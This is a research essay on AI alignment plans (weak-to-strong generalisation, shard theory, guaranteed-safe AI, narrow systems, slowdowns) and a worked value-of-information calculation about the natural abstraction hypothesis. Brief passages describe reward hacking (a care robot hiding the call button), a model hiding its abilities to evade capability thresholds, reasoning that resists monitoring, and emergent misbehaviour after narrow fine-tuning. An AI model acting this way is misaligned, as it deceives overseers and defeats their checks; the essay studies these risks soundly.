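Debate tries to make the judge better informed. Weak-to-strong generalisation leaves the supervisor weak and relies on the student to get past its mistakes. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong language models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. According to the summary in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model that learned only from a GPT-2-level model's labels recovered a substantial fraction of the gap between them. The usual measure, which *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) also uses, is the performance gap recovered:

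PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the score the strong model gets when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap.

The plan assumes that the student already has the concept that the supervisor's labels imperfectly express, and that it can adopt this concept more easily than it can learn the supervisor's mistakes. Theoretical work supports the first assumption. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, conclude that weak-to-strong generalization depends on what the student learned before it saw the supervisor's labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the labels as drawing out features that the student already has.

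The second half holds only for some mistakes. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 actions as harmful or harmless and gets 800 right. Of its 200 mistakes, 120 are random, and the other 80 come from calling an action harmless whenever nobody notices the harm. A student that knows what harm is can ignore the random mistakes. If it also learns the supervisor's pattern, it stops improving at 920 right, which closes 60% of the gap between the supervisor and perfect labeling. In Yao and colleagues' theory, the student likewise improves at first and then stalls at the supervisor's bias.

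*Trust Functions* (2026) describes one remedy, in which a small network uses the weak model's activations to predict which of that model's labels are right and keeps only those for training. But the weak model may not represent everything that matters for the task, and its labels can't convey what it doesn't represent.

Teaching the student human values from rough judgments requires the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which values are a ready-made concept for the labels to point to, whereas teaching it facts requires only that it have the concepts those facts involve. In the 2023 experiments, the best method recovered nearly 80% of the gap on standard language tasks, but ordinary training recovered only about 10% when the labels were about which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer. This could be because human preferences are not a single concept that models already have, though there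 are other possible explanations.

### Shard theory

Patterned mistakes are especially dangerous when people don't know what they have left out. Quintin Pope, a leading researcher in shard theory, starts from this worry. Shard theory describes a mind's values as many learned drives, or shards, each of which becomes active in certain situations. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, Pope argued that an AI system should, as far as possible, form its values by the same process as people. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph records the colours more exactly, but a second painter also reproduces things that nobody thought to measure, such as the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint.

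The plan assumes that when reward strengthens a drive, the drive attaches to a concept people would recognise. Suppose a care robot gets a reward when a patient stops pressing the call button. If the robot acted on its concept of the patient's comfort, it may come to value comfort. If it acted on the concept "the button is quiet", it may learn to put the button out of reach. The robot therefore needs to share our concepts of the things we care about, such as comfort and pain. Nobody has to specify how much each one should matter, because the robot learns that in training.

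Pope's main reason for optimism is that brains and language models learn in similar ways, mostly by predicting what comes next, with some learning from reward. He thinks values also affect which plans come to mind. When people think about getting someone's mother out of a burning building, they imagine firefighters carrying her out, not an explosion throwing her clear. A model that learned from human writing may have a similar bias. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the camera gives finer control over whatever people can measure. Pope answered that the analogy fails there, because only deep learning can currently produce a capable system.

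The experimental evidence is mostly about the form of the drives. The maze network's two competing goals fit the idea that drives depend on context, and so does Li and colleagues' finding that models trained on bad advice misbehaved less on prompts unlike their training. Neither result shows that drives attach to concepts people would endorse.

If a few drives attach to the wrong concepts, the other drives may outweigh them, so an alignment approach based on shard theory could fail gradually. Gradual failure becomes less likely if the system searches hard enough to find the rare plans that satisfy a faulty drive while doing great damage to everything else.

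### Guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI, an approach Davidad and colleagues set out in 2024, is meant to make the system's own concepts irrelevant. People build a formal model of the relevant part of the world and write a specification of what must not happen. A verifier then allows an action only if there is a proof that the action meets the specification in the model, or a calculated limit on the risk that it does not.

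The plan assumes that people can write "harm" as a condition on the variables of the formal model. It relies mainly on the claim in the natural abstraction hypothesis that good small summaries of the world exist, and much less on the claim that different minds learn the same ones.

An insulin pump is a favourable case because the model can track insulin, meals and blood glucose, and the specification can require that glucose stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. But a proof about glucose doesn't protect the patient from an infection where the needle enters the skin, because the model has no variable for the skin. For a system that advises a government, nobody knows which variables to include, and people's concepts may conflict. *Convergence of abstractions* gives the example of whether and how "freedom" applies to a particular situation.

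Suppose the proof shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is adequate, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The upper bound on the overall chance of harm is then about 1%, and a better proof would hardly lower it.

Nobody has yet given such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system in an open environment, so the best figures come from ordinary software. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed computer systems with formal proofs of correctness and found 16 bugs, all caused by false assumptions that the proofs relied on.

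If the world is too complicated for people to model, an AI system could write the model. People would then have to understand the system's variables before they could write a specification in them, which is the translation problem again.

### Copying the brain's social drives

In the account of Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, much of the brain, including the cortex, starts out knowing very little and learns a model of the world. A smaller part, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives, including social ones such as compassion and the desire for approval. To avoid having to write down human values, he proposes that researchers find out how these social drives work and build similar ones into AI systems with a brain-like design. Pope also wants to copy the source of human values, but puts more weight on the learning process than on the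 innate drives.

This plan depends less on the hypothesis because human brains already solve a version of the problem. Genes can't specify which neurons will represent "my friend is upset", since each child learns its own concepts, yet most children come to care about their friends. Byrnes thinks that simple innate detectors, such as those for faces and voices, help the innate part of the brain find the right learned concepts. An AI system would therefore need only some concept of other people's feelings and signals that reliably occur together with those feelings. A system that learned only from text might have the concept but would lack signals such as faces and voices.

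There are no experimental results, because nobody understands the social drives well enough to copy them. A partial copy might be worse than none. For example, a system that wanted approval but lacked compassion would have a strong reason to learn what people like to hear. Even a perfect copy would have human faults, since people with these drives still hurt each other.

### Do narrow systems avoid the problem?

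A plan to keep AI systems narrow can still rely on the natural abstraction hypothesis, even though a system that only predicts how proteins fold doesn't need a concept of a person. The plan needs a definition of "narrow", and that definition may use concepts the system has to share. Buhl and colleagues limit their hypothetical system to questions about AI research and exclude questions that involve "(some notion of) value judgements". Someone has to decide whether "Which of these experiments is worth running?" involves a value judgment. If the developers leave that decision to a model, the model has to share their concept of a value judgment.

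Buhl and colleagues also limit the system in ways that don't depend on its concepts. The copy that runs experiments works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and the developers then reset the data centre. These limits are on network access and running time, so they apply equally to a system with alien concepts. They don't remove the problem completely, because people still have to decide whether to believe the research paper the system sends back. Buhl and colleagues use debate for that step.

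Training a general system on a narrow task doesn't make the system narrow. The model trained to give bad advice about cars went on to suggest bank robbery, apparently because it already had a concept of villains. A model trained only on proteins has no such concepts to draw on, but it also can't do most of the work people want from AI systems. People would still have to agree on which uses of its predictions are harmful, but the model wouldn't need to share their concept of harm.

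### Slowing or halting development

People impose a halt on development on one another, so it doesn't require AI systems to share any concepts with them. But any rule short of a complete halt needs a way to decide which models it covers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the high-impact capabilities that make it a systemic risk. Inspectors can count operations without agreeing on what harm is. But the count is a proxy, and a developer with more efficient methods could train a more dangerous model while staying under the threshold.

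A rule can also refer to dangerous abilities directly. OpenAI places Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. People have to agree on what counts as "well-protected", but they can do that among themselves with tests and examples. The rule becomes unreliable if the model knows the threshold and has a reason to seem less capable than it is. Shared concepts wouldn't stop the model from hiding its abilities, and could make hiding them easier.

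Some proposed limits do depend on shared concepts. Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard to keep written reasoning monitorable. Inspectors would need to agree on what counts as readable, perhaps with the 0–4 scale, and would rely on a language model to apply it. Voluntary pressure may not be enough. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI released Astra while acknowledging that its reasoning was harder to monitor.

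A slowdown also postpones the need for shared concepts but doesn't remove it. When development resumes, developers will need one of the other plans, so it matters a lot whether they use the slowdown to find out which concepts AI systems share with us.

| Plan | What it assumes | Version of the hypothesis it needs | If concepts match only partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | The model's words mean the same to the reader. | Minds pick from a common menu of concepts, and the model keeps reasoning in words. | Warnings stay useful, but a clean record means less. |
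| Debate | Debaters can explain the reasons for true answers to the judge. | People can learn the system's concepts from explanations. | True answers that are hard to explain lose to familiar false ones. |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | The student already has the concept that the labels express. | The student shares the concepts it is learning about; for values, it has values as a ready-made concept. | The student learns the supervisor's patterned mistakes. |
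| Shard theory | Reward attaches drives to concepts that people recognise. | AI systems share the things that people value. | Some drives go wrong; others may outweigh them unless the system searches hard. |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | People can write "harm" in the variables of a formal model. | Good small summaries of the world exist, and people can understand them. | The guarantee holds inside the model and fails for whatever it leaves out. |
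| Copying social drives | Innate signals can find the system's concepts of other people's feelings. | The system has some such concept, in any form. | The system may get some drives without others, such as a desire for approval without compassion. |
| Narrow systems | People can draw and enforce the boundary. | None for physical limits; shared concepts of subjects if a model enforces the boundary. | Physical limits hold, but limits on subject matter leak. |
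| Slowing or halting | People can agree on a line. | None for a complete halt or a count of operations; more if a model has to apply the rule. | The halt still works, but development may resume without a plan that does. |

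## What the answer is worth: a worked calculation

Finding out which concepts AI systems share with people takes research time that could go to any of the plans above. Whether it is worth that time depends partly on what people would do with the answer. If a doctor would prescribe the same drug whatever a blood test shows, the test is useless for that decision, however accurate it is. Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected chance of success if people choose a plan after learning the answer, minus the expected chance if they choose now. This value is above zero only if some possible answer would change their choice.

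*Natural Abstractions* lists four ways work on the hypothesis could help alignment. Only one comes from knowing whether the hypothesis is true, because the answer affects which other research looks promising. The other three concern tools, such as a better definition of "agency" or a better way to interpret neural networks.

### Probabilities that Wentworth has stated

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (June 2024), Wentworth gave a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien concepts, and wrote that a 99% probability of doom would be entirely reasonable in that case. The remaining 80–90% is close to the 85% or more he had given to a related claim, that the hypothesis is true and the things people value are natural abstractions. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't give a number.

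At the end of 2024, Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome below 50%, mainly because he no longer expected alignment researchers to settle soon on a shared approach. Alien concepts can account for at most about 20 percentage points of the bad outcomes, so at least about 30 points must come from worlds where the hypothesis basically holds. By his numbers, someone who learned that the hypothesis was true should still put the chance of a bad outcome at about 38% or more (0.30 ÷ 0.8).

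### Two plans and three possible answers

The numbers in this example are invented. Developers have to choose between a concept plan, such as retargeting a system's search, which relies on the system's version of human concepts, and a fallback that needs no shared concepts, such as a halt on development. The table gives the probability of each version of the hypothesis and each plan's chance of success.

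| | Strong version holds | Only a partial version holds | Hypothesis fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Concept plan succeeds | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Fallback succeeds | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the developers choose now, the concept plan gives them

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.34,

which is better than 0.25. If they first learn which version is true, they still use the concept plan in the strong and partial cases, and switch to the fallback only if the hypothesis fails. That gives them

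0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.38.

Full information is therefore worth 0.04, and all of it comes from learning of failure.

Suppose instead that they can learn only whether the strong version holds. If it does, they use the concept plan. If it doesn't, the probabilities become 0.75 for the partial version and 0.25 for failure, so the concept plan succeeds with probability 0.275, which is still better than the fallback. They use the concept plan either way, so the answer is worth nothing to them, even though a proof of the strong version would be very good news.

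If the middle figure is 0.2 instead of 0.35, the concept plan does badly when concepts match only partly, and its overall chance of success falls to 0.25, the same as the fallback's. With full information, the developers use the concept plan only if the strong version holds, and their chance rises to 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.32. Full information is then worth 0.07. Learning only whether the strong version holds is also worth 0.07, because the fallback is the better choice in both of the other cases.

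The next table repeats the calculation for other values of the middle figure.

| Concept plan's chance if only the partial version holds | Worth of full information | Worth of learning only whether the strong version holds | Worth of learning only whether the hypothesis fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
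| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 |

Which answer matters depends on whether the partial version is enough for the plan. If it is, researchers should look for signs of failure. If it isn't, they should find out whether the strong version holds, and the developers could make little use of a refutation of the weakest version.

The middle figure could also be investigated. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.35 or 0.1. Learning only which value is correct would be worth 0.03, compared with 0.055 for learning which version of the hypothesis is true. Developers could study the figure without a theory of abstraction, by giving a small system a deliberately imperfect concept and measuring how hard the system can optimise before the plan breaks.

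### How good the fallback is

Learning that the hypothesis fails is worth the probability that it fails times the gain from switching plans, or 0.2 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.04. It would be worth nothing if the fallback were no better than the concept plan when the hypothesis fails.

If Wentworth's 99% probability of doom held whatever people did, no plan could succeed more than 1% of the time, and learning of failure would be worth at most 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. But his story begins with people building systems far more powerful than themselves, so the 99% assumes they go ahead. An answer that persuaded them to stop could be worth much more. It would have to persuade governments and companies as well as alignment researchers, which would be hard to do with a theorem about latent variables. Repeated failures to translate concepts in a widely used system would probably be more convincing.

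### Answers that are wrong, late or about something else

The calculation assumes that the answer is always right. A less reliable test might detect a real failure 80% of the time and give a false alarm in 10% of the cases where the hypothesis holds at least partly. With the original figures, correct alarms would raise the chance of success by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032. False alarms would lower it by 0.013, because the developers would give up a plan that succeeds about 41% of the time for one that succeeds 25% of the time. The test is therefore worth about 0.019, about half as much as a perfect one. If the false-alarm rate were 25%, the developers would do better to ignore the test.

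A theorem can also mislead by being true of ideal reasoners but false of the networks that developers train. One commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* objects that a popular theory of learning describes a learner that tries every setting of a network's parameters on all the data, whereas real training makes only small changes that each improve performance a little. He estimates, without having worked out the mathematics, that the number of training steps grows exponentially with the size of the largest piece of machinery that a network has to find in one go. If a piece with *n* parts takes e^(0.1*n*) steps, a solution whose 1,000 parts are useless until all are in place would take about 10⁴³ steps, whereas twenty separately useful pieces of 50 parts each would take about 3,000 steps in total.

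An ideal reasoner might have a concept that a trained network never reaches, and two networks might differ because only one had useful intermediate steps toward it. With the original figures, a mistaken proof of the strong version does no harm, because the developers would have used the concept plan anyway. With the middle figure at 0.2, they would use that plan because of the proof, so the mistake would do harm.

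Other gaps between theorems and real systems have narrowed. Several results that Chan and colleagues reviewed in 2023 held only in the limit of infinite distance. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it long before that information could reach another galaxy. A theorem about that limit is therefore not useful for describing gears. Natural latents, the later version of the theory, work at finite distances and have explicit error terms.

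An answer may also come too late. If there is an even chance that developers commit themselves before it arrives, full information is worth 0.02 instead of 0.04. At the end of 2024, Wentworth thought AI systems able to improve themselves across the board were either about ten years away or only two or three. He thought ten years more likely, and expected a slump in AI within about a year if that was right. The slump has not come, which is some evidence for the shorter timeline, in which such systems would arrive between now and the end of 2027. He and Lorell also estimated in 2024 that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track.

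### A proof that comes with tools

The calculation also leaves out anything a proof provides besides the answer. A constructive proof would show that the shared concepts exist and how to find them in a network. If such a method raised the concept plan's chance of success by 0.05 in both the strong and the partial case, it would be worth 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. That is as much as full information was worth in the original example, although the method would not change the developers' choice.

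If tools are the main benefit, researchers should judge work on the hypothesis by how close it comes to a usable method, and the theory is still some way from one. Natural latents leave open how a network encodes a concept and cover little of the laws that connect the summary quantities, such as the gas laws, according to *The Plan − 2025 Update*. There is also no efficient way to go from the summary back to a realistic example of the details. Someone checking what a network's concept of "healthy" covers might want to do this to generate patients who fit the concept and look at them.

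### Theory or experiment

Chan, Lang and Jenner agree that it is very valuable to find out how far machine-learning systems learn concepts that people understand, but they doubt that theory is a good way to do it. In 2021 Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, and in April, September and December he sounded optimistic about running experiments soon. By March 2023 there had been no major test. *Natural Abstractions* argues that ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on the same question.

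In *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth reports that theory had moved faster than he expected and practice slower, and calls this "a potential red flag for theory coming decoupled from reality". Two attempts to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, had basically failed, but a test on a small image network had gone better. He and Lorell then spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would change natural latents inside an image generator, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head. The editor did not work very well, and they later called the project a major mistake because they had learned so little from it.

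This test was so complicated that its failure did not show which part was wrong, which supports Wentworth's defence of going slowly. He says that, for the details he has yet to settle, it is hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing. He also worries that findings about today's networks will not apply to future ones.

Wentworth thinks experimental researchers should mostly study image networks, because text already consists of human abstractions. Researchers can learn a lot from a language model about how the words "human" and "dog" go together, but getting from there to facts about people and dogs is complicated. One critic answered that text and images both reflect the structure of the world, and that many questions about how networks learn have the same answer for both. Wentworth seems to be right about testing this hypothesis, since a language model may simply have picked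 up its concepts from human writing.

Tom McGrath, who studied which human concepts the chess program AlphaZero had learned, suggests trying to extract new scientific knowledge from a model like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. That would be an even better test, because the model learned from molecules instead of prose and scientists could check the extracted concepts in the laboratory.

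McGrath also supports the hypothesis. He considers it, along with debate, the most exciting conceptual work in alignment, because he thinks it is plausibly true, would be extremely useful if true, and can be studied through both theory and experiment. These are good reasons to use plans that rely on the hypothesis, but weaker reasons to spend years confirming it, because someone who already finds it plausible enough to act on may do nothing differently once it is confirmed.

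### Is it the right bottleneck?

Yudkowsky's larger doubt, that machine-learning methods can't reliably point a system in any intended direction, changes the calculation more than any of the corrections above. Suppose there is only an even chance that developers can aim a system, and that the concept plan always fails if they can't. The plan's three chances of success fall to 0.3, 0.175 and 0.025, and its overall chance falls to 0.17, so the developers now choose the fallback. Full information about the hypothesis is worth only 0.01, because they would switch to the concept plan only if they learned that the strong version was true.

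Learning whether they can aim the system is worth 0.045. If they can, the original figures apply, and they get 0.34 instead of 0.25. Once they know that aiming works, full information about the hypothesis is worth 0.04 again. On these figures, researchers should study aiming first, and the hypothesis becomes worth settling if aiming turns out to work. The order matters more because the same small group of people could do either kind of research, so doing both at once would slow each down.

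Wentworth hopes to avoid this problem by retargeting the search instead of relying on training, but the same calculation then applies to the chance that retargeting works.

Steven Byrnes, who proposes copying the brain's social drives, has argued that work on natural abstractions misses the most important bottlenecks, as Chan and colleagues note. His plan only needs the system to have some concept of other people's feelings, in any form, so most possible answers about the hypothesis would not change the plan.

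Wentworth's reply to doubts about priority is that he chooses research that would serve many plans, not just one. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he says he looks for "robust bottlenecks", problems that block many different plans. His example is someone in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier out of solid material, without knowing which material will work. She should learn to make prototypes quickly and find ways to see the electric fields inside them, since both will help whichever material she ends up using. He expects that a problem that blocks many of the paths people have thought of will also block the ones they haven't.

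Wentworth finds abstraction in problems that look unrelated. Some theorists, for instance, want a mathematical test that could check a physics simulation, particle by particle, for something like a bacterium that copies itself. The copies will never match atom for atom, so the test needs a definition of "the same kind of thing". Wentworth thinks this definition is about 80% of the problem.

A theory of abstraction could also be useful if the hypothesis turned out to be false. People would then have to translate their concepts directly into the system's, with no shared ones in between, and would need to understand both sets. One writer who makes this argument admits that Newton found his laws of motion without such a theory, so researchers might manage without one here too.

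However, the reply covers only the plans that Wentworth doesn't consider doomed for other reasons. He argues that half a dozen popular ideas that don't depend on understanding abstraction will fail anyway. In the example, this means setting the fallback's chance close to zero. The concept plan is then the best choice in every case, so learning whether the hypothesis is true has no decision value. His argument is a good reason to develop the theory and its tools, but the case for settling the question itself has to come from people who think that a halt, or some other plan without shared concepts, has a real chance.

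In a later review of *Natural Abstractions*, one of its authors guessed that people discussed the subject much less than in 2023. Wentworth was writing less about it and had stopped mentoring in a programme that trains new researchers. Other work had become popular, such as tests of dangerous abilities and experiments on deliberately misaligned models. The author thought many people might also have quietly become more pessimistic about the research.
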